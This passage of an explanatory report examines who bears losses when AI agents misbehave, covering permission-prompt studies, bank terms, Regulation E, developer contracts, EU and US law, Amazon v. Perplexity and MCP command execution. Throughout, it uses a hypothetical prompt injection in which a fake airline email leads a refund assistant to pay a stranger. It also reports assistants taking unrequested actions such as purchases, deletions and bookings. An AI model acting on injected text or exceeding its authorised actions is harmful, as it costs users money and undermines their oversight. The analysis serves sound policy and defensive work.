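Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the total to 89.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which may have made them less careful than usual. Anthropic also benefits when people let its agents run for longer. But neither point is likely to explain all of such a large gap between the classifier and the testers.

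Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

### A test with ordinary users

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people more like Ruth. The 113 participants lived in the United States and didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond them.

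Yan compared three designs. The first asked the participant about every action. In the second, a model let some actions through and asked about the rest. In the third, participants beforehand set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The table shows how often participants said yes when the assistant asked to do something outside the task.

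| Action outside the task | Asked about everything | Model screened first | User set rules first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
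| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The screening model worked as intended and referred all seven of these actions to the participants, who then approved nearly half of them. When a check leaves the final decision to the user, its effectiveness depends on the user's judgment.

The group with its own rules approved the most actions. These participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions one at a time. Of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically. People in all three groups felt they had a high degree of control.

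Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Someone who is offered travel insurance and wants it has arguably just authorized it, and calling the airport is harmless. Excluding the airport call, the approval rates are still about 32%, 40% and 61%. The day was also a simulation with no real money at stake, and Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later than the others. Still, these results make it hard to argue that a user's click shows the assistant stayed within its instructions.

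### Consent fatigue and other ways to ask

Consent fatigue is when people see so many approval requests that they start approving them without reading. This is fairly reasonable from the user's side, because if one request in a thousand is dangerous, always approving is right 99.9% of the time. When the assistant asked about everything, Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt. At that rate, a hundred prompts a day would take about 13 minutes, mostly spent approving harmless requests.

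Many people find ways to avoid permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two. Users can confine the agent to a sandbox, which takes effort to set up, or turn off the prompts with an option whose name includes "dangerously". By June 2026, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the person may just be tired.

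Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, so fatigue isn't the only problem. A prompt can also leave unclear what the user is agreeing to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. One prompt showed a short, ordinary-looking command to run a setup script, but approving it meant running whatever the script contained.

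Operators have several alternatives to asking about every step.

In plan review, the assistant shows the user what it intends to do before it starts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests they read the plans, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different approach. Anthropic told NIST that plans have to be short enough to read. The operator's code also has to hold the assistant to the plan the user approved.

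Asking consumers to confirm only irreversible actions should mean they give each prompt more attention. But about a third of Yan's participants who approved every action individually still agreed to permanently delete a file nobody had asked the assistant to delete. Operators may also overlook some irreversible actions. Vogel points out that nobody can take back an intimate disclosure, whereas a shop may refund a mistaken purchase.

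Code can enforce a spending limit without the user's attention. A ceiling of $50 per purchase would have allowed both the insurance and the lounge pass in Yan's study, so the user also needs to limit the total and who can receive money. Even these limits can miss a cost that arrives later. According to Vogel, Forbes reported that the investor Jason Yeh asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations, and it booked a table, which led to a $200 cancellation fee. If the booking itself was free, a spending limit would not have blocked it.

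In logged-out mode, a browser agent works in a browser where the user isn't signed in to anything. It can compare hotel prices, but it can't read the user's mail or use a card saved in their account. A malicious page can still bias its recommendations. The user then has to log in and book the hotel themselves, so they give up some convenience at the step where a mistake would do the most harm.

Watching the agent work is a poor substitute for these controls. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people avoided manipulative website designs better in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent, partly by stopping the task whenever the agent did something unexpected. But they also narrowed their attention to the agent's chosen path, and some missed actions because the screen changed too fast.

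### What consumer assistants do by default

Most people never change a default, so the operator decides how much protection they get. Michael and Roesner tested the Claude and ChatGPT products in late May and early June 2026.

| Product | Default in the tests | What a user could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude chatbot and Claude Cowork | Asked the user about actions, with some automated review | Could let an automated reviewer decide more |
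| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked before every action that a permission covered | Could not turn the prompts off or approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Offered no permission settings for its remote browser | Nothing |

An agent without user settings may still ask for confirmation. OpenAI's earlier browser agent, Operator, asked for it before sensitive steps such as placing an order, but the product determined when to ask, and users couldn't set a rule of their own.

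On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, a classifier lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones, while Claude looks for another way to do the task. The safety figures in the announcement come from Claude Code, although Anthropic says it used what it learned there to strengthen auto mode in all its products. A classifier that recognizes a command to delete a database may be worse at recognizing an email that would embarrass Ruth.

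Ruth would find a default for each kind of action easier to understand than a classifier that sorts actions into safe and risky. By default, the assistant could read the accounts she has linked, would have to ask before it sends anything, and could buy only from shops she has chosen, up to a set amount. She could then predict what the assistant would do instead of finding out when it acts.

### Payment losses

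In October 2026 Bank of America emailed customers to ask them not to give their usernames or passwords to AI assistants. It reminded those who did so anyway that "you’re responsible for activity resulting from that access". Keverenge (2026), in *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*, notes that the warning doesn't override federal protection for transfers that are truly unauthorized.

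From November 24, Wells Fargo's online banking terms include a section on outside AI agents that makes customers responsible for what their agents do, including any mistakes the agents make, according to Colliander (2026) in *Bankerna*. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) describes the change in similar terms.

Regulation E is the federal protection for electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account, including debit card payments. Credit cards come under a different rule. Regulation E defines a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it (12 CFR 1005.2(m)).

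When a thief uses a lost or stolen card or code, the consumer loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning it is gone, and usually at most $500 if she takes longer. She can lose more if an unauthorized transfer appears on her statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days.

The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of access to the account. This exception lasts until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. Under the official commentary, it applies even if the person does more than the consumer allowed. If Ruth lends her brother her debit card to buy groceries and he buys a television, she bears the loss. The exception doesn't apply to someone who got the card from the consumer by fraud or robbery.

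This exception is hard to apply to an AI assistant. Suppose Ruth gives one her bank password, and a fake invoice in her mail leads it to pay a stranger. The bank can argue that she gave the operator access and that the operator's software exceeded its authority, just as her brother exceeded his. Ruth can argue that the stranger initiated the payment and that she never gave him access.

Her position is weaker if the assistant makes a mistake without an attacker, because the commentary holds the consumer responsible for that kind of overstepping. If the assistant buys the wrong suitcase and the shop delivers it, the bank can also argue that she received a benefit. Her position is stronger if thieves steal her password from the operator and use it themselves, since she never gave it to them.

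The wording raises two more problems. A "person" in Regulation E is a human being or an organization, and software is neither, so a court would have to decide whether the operator made the transfer or whether Ruth did, using the assistant as a tool. A token from the bank also may not count as an access device, because the regulation defines the term as something the consumer can use to start transfers, and Ruth never uses the token herself.

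No court or regulator appears to have settled these questions for AI agents. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the protections "murky".

Regulators have begun to look at the banks' terms, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported on December 8 that California is examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses to customers who give AI agents access to their accounts.

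Federal law also doesn't let consumers sign away these protections in a contract with their bank, and under the commentary a customer's carelessness doesn't increase her liability. Bank of America's warning is therefore correct only where the exception applies.

In court, the bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. This could be difficult because, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. The bank's case is easier if it can show that Ruth shared the password.

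### The user's choice and the operator's design

There is a decent case for leaving some losses with users, since they get the convenience and choose to link their bank accounts. When banks complained about agents in customers' accounts, the White House adviser David Sacks replied that customers had shared their data willingly. Vogel, who wants stricter rules, says that help from agents can be transformative for people stretched by caregiving or a disability. If operators had to pay for every mistake, they might remove the features these people need most. Users who were compensated for every loss would also have less reason to think about which accounts they link.

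But this argument depends on the user knowing the risk. Ruth knows her bank balance and how much a lost refund would hurt. She doesn't know three things the operator can find out: how often an email can mislead the model, whether the operator limits where money can go, and how tired she will be by the fiftieth approval prompt.

The operator also influences the user's answers through the approval design it chooses. Yan's participants supervised the same actions with the same descriptions, but blocked about 60% of the unnecessary actions when the assistant asked about every action and about 40% when they had set rules first. An operator that picks a design after seeing results like these can predict roughly how many bad requests its users will approve, so it can't reasonably treat each of those approvals as the user's own informed decision.

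Vogel asks operators to decide before launch who will investigate an unauthorized action, who can stop it and how users get their money back. She also wants independent testers to confirm that an assistant disconnects when a user revokes its access. That check would have helped the Instinct tester.

For payments, operators could encourage care as Regulation E does, by leaving the consumer with a small loss if she reports a problem quickly and a larger one if she doesn't. Ruth would still have a reason to read her statements and link only the accounts she needs, but she wouldn't lose her savings because of an email she never saw.

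## What contracts and laws assign to each company

The contract between Wrenfield and its model developer determines much of what happens between the two companies after a refund goes to a stranger. It can't limit what Ruth may claim, because she never agreed to it. Her claims depend on her agreement with Wrenfield and on the law where she lives.

### Renting a model

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let a company build Claude into products for its own users. They don't mention tool calls, but their general clauses leave the risk of those calls with the customer. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account and must judge whether the model's outputs suit its purpose and where a person should review them. Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and doesn't promise error-free outputs. A refund call is an output, so Wrenfield bears the risk of running it.

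Anthropic also indemnifies its business customers, meaning it promises to cover their legal costs and damages if an outsider sues. This indemnity applies only to claims that the service or its outputs violate intellectual property rights, so it doesn't cover a theft. In return, customers indemnify Anthropic for claims related to their inputs, which include anything they or their users submit to the model. The fake airline notice arguably counts as an input, since Wrenfield's harness submitted it.

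OpenAI's May 2025 *Services Agreement* addresses the operator's product more directly, making the customer responsible for what people do through its application and solely responsible for all use of the outputs. OpenAI must follow its own security measures and, on request, provide an independent audit report once a year. It indemnifies the customer only for intellectual property claims, while the customer indemnifies OpenAI for any third-party claim related to the application. If Ruth sued OpenAI over Wrenfield's assistant, Wrenfield would probably have to pay for OpenAI's defense and any damages.

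Both companies limit their liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and both generally exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. The cap doesn't apply to the indemnities. OpenAI replaced its agreement on January 1, 2026, but kept the 12-month cap and the exclusion, according to the *OpenAI Business Terms* page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

Suppose Wrenfield pays its developer $200,000 a year and loses $2 million on 5,000 refunds of $400 each. Under the cap, it could recover at most a tenth of that loss, and only if it showed that the developer had broken the contract. OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. If the documentation said that a tool always waits for approval and the tool didn't, Wrenfield would have a claim. Its claim would be much weaker if the model simply acted on a stranger's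 email.

Customers get less protection for products still in testing. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* offer no indemnity for beta services and cap liability at $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services.

### Running one's own assistant

When someone uses ChatGPT or Claude directly, the developer is also the operator. Even so, the terms for individuals make the user responsible for the agent's actions, much as the business terms make Wrenfield responsible.

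OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users responsible for the actions of "dots and related agentic features" and for the content these features share on the user's behalf. Users must also set appropriate limits, review what the agents do, monitor their accounts, and promptly raise payment errors with the bank or payment provider. A separate clause makes users solely responsible for what they do through connected apps, which they use at their own risk.

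Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for "all Actions", meaning things the service does on the user's behalf. Users agree that actions may not work as intended and that they shouldn't rely on them without independently confirming their accuracy. This is sensible advice for factual answers, but a user can confirm that an email went to the right person only after it has been sent.

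OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) set a slightly higher cap than Anthropic's and don't ask individuals to indemnify the company. The main terms compare as follows:

| Terms | Who answers for the agent's actions | Who indemnifies whom | Cap on the developer's liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, business | Customer | Anthropic for intellectual property; customer for its inputs and prohibited uses | 12 months' fees |
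| OpenAI, business (May 2025) | Customer | OpenAI for intellectual property; customer for its application, content and prohibited uses | 12 months' fees |
| Anthropic, individual | User | User indemnifies Anthropic | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
| OpenAI, individual | User | No indemnity from individuals | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |

A subscriber who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI. OpenAI's terms also require arbitration, except for small claims, and rule out class actions. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account.

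Anthropic's terms depend on the type of plan. Its consumer terms cover the Free, Pro and Max plans, even for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, and its commercial terms cover the Team and Enterprise plans. A December 2025 version of Google's terms for Gemini Enterprise makes the customer "solely responsible" for configuring the agents, authorizing their access, supervising them, and everything they do.

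An employer can do at least some of that work, but Yan's results suggest that individuals supervise agents poorly. These terms apply only as far as the law permits, and courts may refuse to enforce parts of them. OpenAI has separate terms for people in Switzerland, the UK and the European Economic Area, where consumer law is stricter.

### Roles under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role, and one company can have several roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Wrenfield is both a provider and a deployer, and Ruth is neither. The company that trains the model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model and has separate duties in that role.

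Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The developer has to give companies like Wrenfield enough documentation to understand what the model can do and what its limits are. Developers of the most powerful models also have to test them against attacks, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Systemic risks are large-scale harms, which wouldn't include a single stolen refund.

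The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must make these systems resistant to manipulation by outsiders, and deployers must follow the provider's instructions, keep logs and assign people to oversee the systems. The EU has postponed these rules from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for most of the uses the Act lists. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the rules now apply from August 2, 2028.

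Article 25 of the EU AI Act divides duties among companies in the supply chain, but only for high-risk systems. A company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then supply information and reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one. Companies that supply tools or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on the information and help they will give.

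A refund assistant isn't high-risk under the Act. Wrenfield has to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI, a duty that took effect in August 2026 as planned, but Article 25 doesn't require the model's developer to help Wrenfield secure the refund tool. If Wrenfield also let the assistant decide which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in installments, even for a $400 purchase, the system would become high-risk. From December 2027, the Act would then require the two companies to cooperate, and Wrenfield could insist on a written agreement with the developer.

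### Data protection and defective products in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no such gap because it applies to nearly all commercial use of personal data. Under it, a controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Wrenfield is the controller for Ruth's bookings and for the mail its assistant reads. The model developer is normally Wrenfield's processor, and Anthropic and OpenAI both attach data processing addenda to their business terms. If Ruth uses ChatGPT directly, OpenAI is the controller.

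Both companies must secure the data in proportion to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. An operator would have trouble defending giving its assistant every customer's booking when the assistant needs only one. If the assistant sends Ruth's itinerary to a stranger, Wrenfield must notify the regulator within 72 hours of discovering the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay.

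People can also claim compensation, including for distress. A processor is liable only if it broke the rules for processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. When both companies are responsible, each owes the victim the full amount and can then recover the other's share. For a prompt injection, the dispute would probably be about whether the developer's own security was adequate. If the model followed a malicious email, that might count as a security failure by the developer, or only as a known limitation that Wrenfield should have planned for.

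The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation without proving carelessness. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI that runs on a supplier's servers. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court can consider its cybersecurity. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. The developer of a rented model could therefore be liable to someone it has no contract with.

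But the directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a stolen refund. If the fake notice instead led the assistant to delete Ruth's family photos from her mailbox, she could claim the cost of restoring them. The attacker's part in the damage wouldn't reduce what a liable company owed her.

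In that case, neither company could use its terms to avoid liability to Ruth, so the directive gives her a better chance of being paid. The companies can still agree between themselves which of them bears the cost. If the developer had to compensate Ruth, it could recover the money from the operator under a contract like OpenAI's, which requires the operator to indemnify the developer for claims about the application.

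The European Commission also proposed a directive on negligence claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025, so each country's own law still governs those claims.

### Negligence and consumer protection in North America

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his tickets, which the airline's policy didn't allow. When he asked for the money, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the case was about a wrong answer rather than an action the chatbot took. Still, if a company is responsible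 for what its chatbot says about refunds, it should probably also be responsible for the refunds its chatbot issues.

The United States has no general federal law that divides liability for AI agents. Melcher, Culp and Harned, in *Building Responsible AI Agents*, describe the division between developers, platforms and users as unresolved. Courts will have to begin with older rules, above all negligence, which makes a company pay for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. A well-known test comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

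*B < P × L*

If the expected loss from fake notices is $2 million a year and comparing the destination with Ruth's card takes a programmer perhaps a day, leaving out the comparison is plainly careless. The test is harder to apply to the developer. Halving the model's failure rate might cost a great deal and make it refuse more honest requests, but it would also prevent losses at every operator that rents the model. A court would need evidence about all those operators, but Wrenfield's dispute would supply figures for only one.

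Many states also bar negligence claims for purely financial losses, to keep people from using such claims to get around their contracts. This could stop Ruth from suing the developer over a lost refund even if she could prove it was careless.

Regulators don't face that obstacle. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims and unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. In *FTC v. Wyndham*, a 2015 case about a hotel group whose systems hackers had broken into three times, a federal appeals court confirmed that weak security can be an unfair practice. An operator could meet that definition if its assistant pays refunds to any account named in an email, since customers can't see or fix the missing check. A developer would be at greater risk of FTC action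 if it exaggerated its model's resistance to attack. Consumers can't sue under the FTC's statute, but many states have similar laws that let them.

Every state also requires companies to tell people when outsiders obtain certain kinds of personal data. Usually the company that owns the data notifies the people affected, and a supplier that holds it has to tell the owner. Even if a stolen refund doesn't trigger these laws, the theft of Ruth's passport number from the same mailbox might.

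NIST's guidance on agents is voluntary, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence regulators' expectations, purchasing requirements and industry practice. In a negligence case, published guidance can also be evidence of what a careful company would have done. If NIST recommends narrow, short-lived tokens and Wrenfield uses broad ones that never expire, Wrenfield will have to explain why. Following the guidance doesn't guarantee a defense, because a court can decide that a whole industry has been careless. Ohio, however, gives businesses a defense to some data-breach claims if their security program follows a recognized framework, including NIST's.

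### Amazon v. Perplexity

The rules so far concern harm to customers, but companies that host accounts also object when an agent they have forbidden enters an account with the customer's permission. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet whose assistant can shop in a user's logged-in Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it wouldn't authorize AI products in its store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognize and block it.

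Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon argued that Perplexity had failed to disclose when its agent was shopping and had sent sensitive data to Perplexity's own servers. Perplexity replied that the law was meant for digital breaking and entering, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). Perplexity also argued that only its users had accessed Amazon's servers.

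Amazon had a strong precedent for its case against Perplexity. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could block another company even when users had shared their passwords with it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had yet applied this rule to AI agents. Judge Maxine Chesney applied it on March 9, 2026, when she ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found that the users' permission didn't replace Amazon's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026).

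The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on August 4. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, which the user's computer carries out on Amazon's site. Perplexity never contacts Amazon's servers directly, whereas Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

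The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. The judges held that "whoever" means a person or an organization and that the assistant is a tool, so the user had accessed Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminals for using an agent, and courts read unclear criminal laws in favor of the accused. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its complaint that the assistant might not choose the best price. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

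Amazon petitioned the full court for a rehearing on August 18 and called the assistant "uniquely reckless", FindLaw reported. On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the lower court.

Because the user did the accessing, the judges didn't need to decide whether Perplexity had authorization, so the ruling doesn't establish that a user's permission overrides the account host's ban. They also left open claims based on contract or on wrongs such as negligence, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms with its users. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision as an improvement on the lower court's. In comments on the same post, the law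 professor Eric Goldman asks where the decision leaves users, whom Amazon might now pursue instead. He also expects courts to look more closely at what an agent's maker does to help its users, though the line between user and maker is not yet clear.

A different design could change the result. Wrenfield's servers contact Ruth's mail provider directly, using her token. If the provider cancelled the token and Wrenfield then used her password instead, the case would look much more like Power Ventures. An assistant that runs its browser in the operator's data center would also face greater legal risk. The ruling therefore favors agents that work inside the user's own browser session, which are the hardest for an account host to recognize or limit. Operators that use scoped tokens get less legal protection, even though they give the host more control.

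### Who pays for Ruth's refund

If the fake airline notice works and Wrenfield's assistant sends Ruth's $400 to a stranger, Ruth has a fairly simple claim against Wrenfield. Wrenfield owed her the money, and paying someone else doesn't normally settle a debt. She doesn't need to know which model Wrenfield used or show that anyone was careless. Regulation E doesn't apply, because the money came from Wrenfield's account, not hers.

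Wrenfield would have a hard time recovering the $400 from the model's developer. The indemnity covers only intellectual property, the developer didn't promise that the model would resist every attack, and Wrenfield had accepted responsibility for how it used the outputs. Wrenfield would also have a hard time recovering the money from the mail provider, which only delivered a message to the person it was addressed to. The company could still try to recover it from the thief, if he can be found.

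This result seems right when the loss comes from a missing check that Wrenfield could have written in a day. It is less satisfactory if Wrenfield tested the assistant and asked Ruth before cancelling any trip, but lost money because a new model version acted on a kind of deceptive email that the old one had ignored. The developer would then have contributed more to the loss, but under standard terms Wrenfield would still bear nearly all of it.

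No American or European court appears to have decided how much a developer owes in a case like that. Because every current model can fail, a court would have to choose a standard for comparison. It could ask whether the model performed worse than its competitors, worse than its published attack rates, or worse than it would have with a safeguard that the developer had but left switched off. Giving operators detailed warnings would strengthen a developer's defense, but the warnings would also prove that the developer knew about the weakness.

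The contract might not protect a developer that knew of a working attack and hid it. OpenAI's liability cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct. Anthropic's has no such exception, but California law governs its contracts with American customers and doesn't let a company limit its liability for harm it causes willfully. Wrenfield would need to prove what the developer knew, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's records.

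## Arguments over who should own the boundary

Under the contracts, Wrenfield bears nearly all of the loss from a stolen refund, but a contract only records what the companies agreed to, and the larger company usually wrote it. People who argue about who *should* have the duty to prevent such a loss use several different tests, often without naming them, and the tests can lead to different answers.

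### Control, information, cost and compensation

A duty can go to whoever controls the risk, whoever knows most about it, whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, or whoever can pay the victim. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the prevention test in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Under this test, the loss should fall on the party that can prevent it most cheaply, which he called the "cheapest cost avoider". That party will then pay for prevention whenever it costs less than the expected loss.

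In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test by asking which party is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the answer. A company that could prevent a harm cheaply but has no way to learn about it would fail this version.

A court applying the negligence formula, *B < P × L*, judges each party separately, so it can find every company careless or none of them. Calabresi's test requires comparing the parties and holding one responsible, even if nobody was careless.

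Suppose 100 operators rent the same model, and each expects to lose $2 million a year to refunds that go to strangers. For $1,000 each, or $100,000 in total, they can add a check that compares the refund's destination with the customer's card, which stops this kind of theft completely. The developer could spend $5 million on training that halves the losses, saving $100 million. The training would be worthwhile if nobody had written the check, but the check saves twice as much for a fiftieth of the price.

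The answer changes for harms that simple code can't catch, such as an email that leads the assistant to cancel a trip the customer still wants. If these harms cost each operator $200,000 a year, the same $5 million of training would save $10 million across all operators. No single operator would pay for it, because each would save only $100,000.

| Test | Refund sent to a stranger | Cancellation the customer didn't want |
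| --- | --- | --- |
| Who controls the risk? | Operator | Operator, through a confirmation step, and the developer in part |
| Who has the information? | Operator, which knows the customer's card | User, who knows which trip she wants, and the developer, which knows how often the model fails |
| Who can prevent it most cheaply? | Operator | Probably the developer |
| Who can pay the victim? | Whichever company has money or insurance | The same |

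Vellante and Case, in SiliconANGLE, also ask who can prove what happened. If only one company has a record of a failure, it could reasonably be required to produce that record or lose the dispute, which would give it a reason to keep good logs.

### The case for the operator

People who think the operator should own the boundary point out that the operator chooses the tools. The fake airline notice is dangerous only because Wrenfield gave one assistant both a mailbox to read and a refund function to call. The developer had no part in that decision. This argument is weaker when the developer supplies the tools as well as the model, or when an outside MCP server changes its tools after the operator connects to it.

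The operator also holds the credentials. Wrenfield decides whether the refund function can reach one customer's bookings or everyone's, but for Ruth's mail it can only pick the narrowest permission the provider offers.

Finally, the operator knows who its users are. Wrenfield has Ruth's login and her booking, so it can tell whether the two match. The maker of a browser agent knows who pays for the subscription, but the shop or bank holds the records that would show whether a purchase is allowed.

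Wrenfield also collects the revenue from the assistant and can switch the assistant off, so it is well placed to make the comparison Calabresi and Hirschoff described. The developer can't tell how much a refund assistant saves in call-center wages.

Together, these premises mean the operator should be responsible for any check that depends on its own tools, credentials and records, but not for the model's susceptibility to malicious text, which the operator can't change.

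The usual objection is that many operators are small, lack security skills and can't inspect the model they rent. The security company OX Security said in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, "Developers are not security engineers", and added that AI coding tools now let people with little technical knowledge release a lot of software.

An operator can check a model's output without inspecting the model, since comparing the refund card with the card that paid works equally well whether the model is good or bad. Small operators' lack of skill is a more serious problem. A two-person travel agency could use a payment service that refunds only the card that paid, or buy a finished assistant from a supplier that has written the checks. If it can do neither, it can leave refunds to a person. This limits what small companies can safely offer, but without the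 duty, customers would bear a risk they never agreed to.

### The case for the developer

When a developer improves its model, the change reaches every product built on it, including those whose operators have never heard of prompt injection. Developers also know the most about their models' weaknesses. If a certain wording works against Wrenfield's assistant, the developer may already have seen it succeed elsewhere.

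These are good reasons to make developers improve their models and warn their customers, but weaker reasons to make a developer responsible for the refund check, which depends on Ruth's booking.

Another complaint is that AI vendors reject security reports they should act on. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* describes how a security company's researchers spent six to eight months reporting flaws that let outsiders steal data, exploit AI browsers or corrupt an assistant's memory. Vendors "almost universally" replied that the flaws weren't their problem. They accepted responsibility for the model but classed prompt injection, browser weaknesses and user error as out of scope.

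The article names no vendor and describes no specific case, so nobody can check whether the refusals were fair. Vendors have a reason to limit what counts as a vulnerability. No fix stops every rewording of an attack, so a developer that paid a reward for each new wording would keep receiving reports indefinitely.

But even a developer that declines to call something a vulnerability can pass the report on to the exposed operator at little cost.

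### Command execution in MCP, 2026

A better-documented dispute concerns the Model Context Protocol, the open standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP client can contact a server over the internet or start one on its own machine. In the second method, called STDIO, the client runs a command from its configuration.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reported that the official software kits for building on MCP would run any command they received. According to The Hacker News (2026), a command unrelated to MCP produced an error only after it had run. Many products let users, and sometimes strangers, set the command in the configuration. Nothing checked whether that person was allowed to run programs on the machine, so these products had no authorization boundary at that point.

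OX Security ran commands on six live commercial platforms and found more than 7,000 servers exposed on the public internet. It asked Anthropic, which created MCP, to change the kits. Anthropic declined, replying that running a command is an explicit part of how these servers work and that "this design does represent a secure default" (quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*).

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* gives the reasoning behind this position. Starting a local server means running a program, so a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". Companies that want to isolate such servers have to do it themselves. The policy discusses attacks between a client and its server, not strangers who edit a configuration, but similar reasoning applies. A function that starts programs can't distinguish the ones the product's owner meant to allow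 from the rest.

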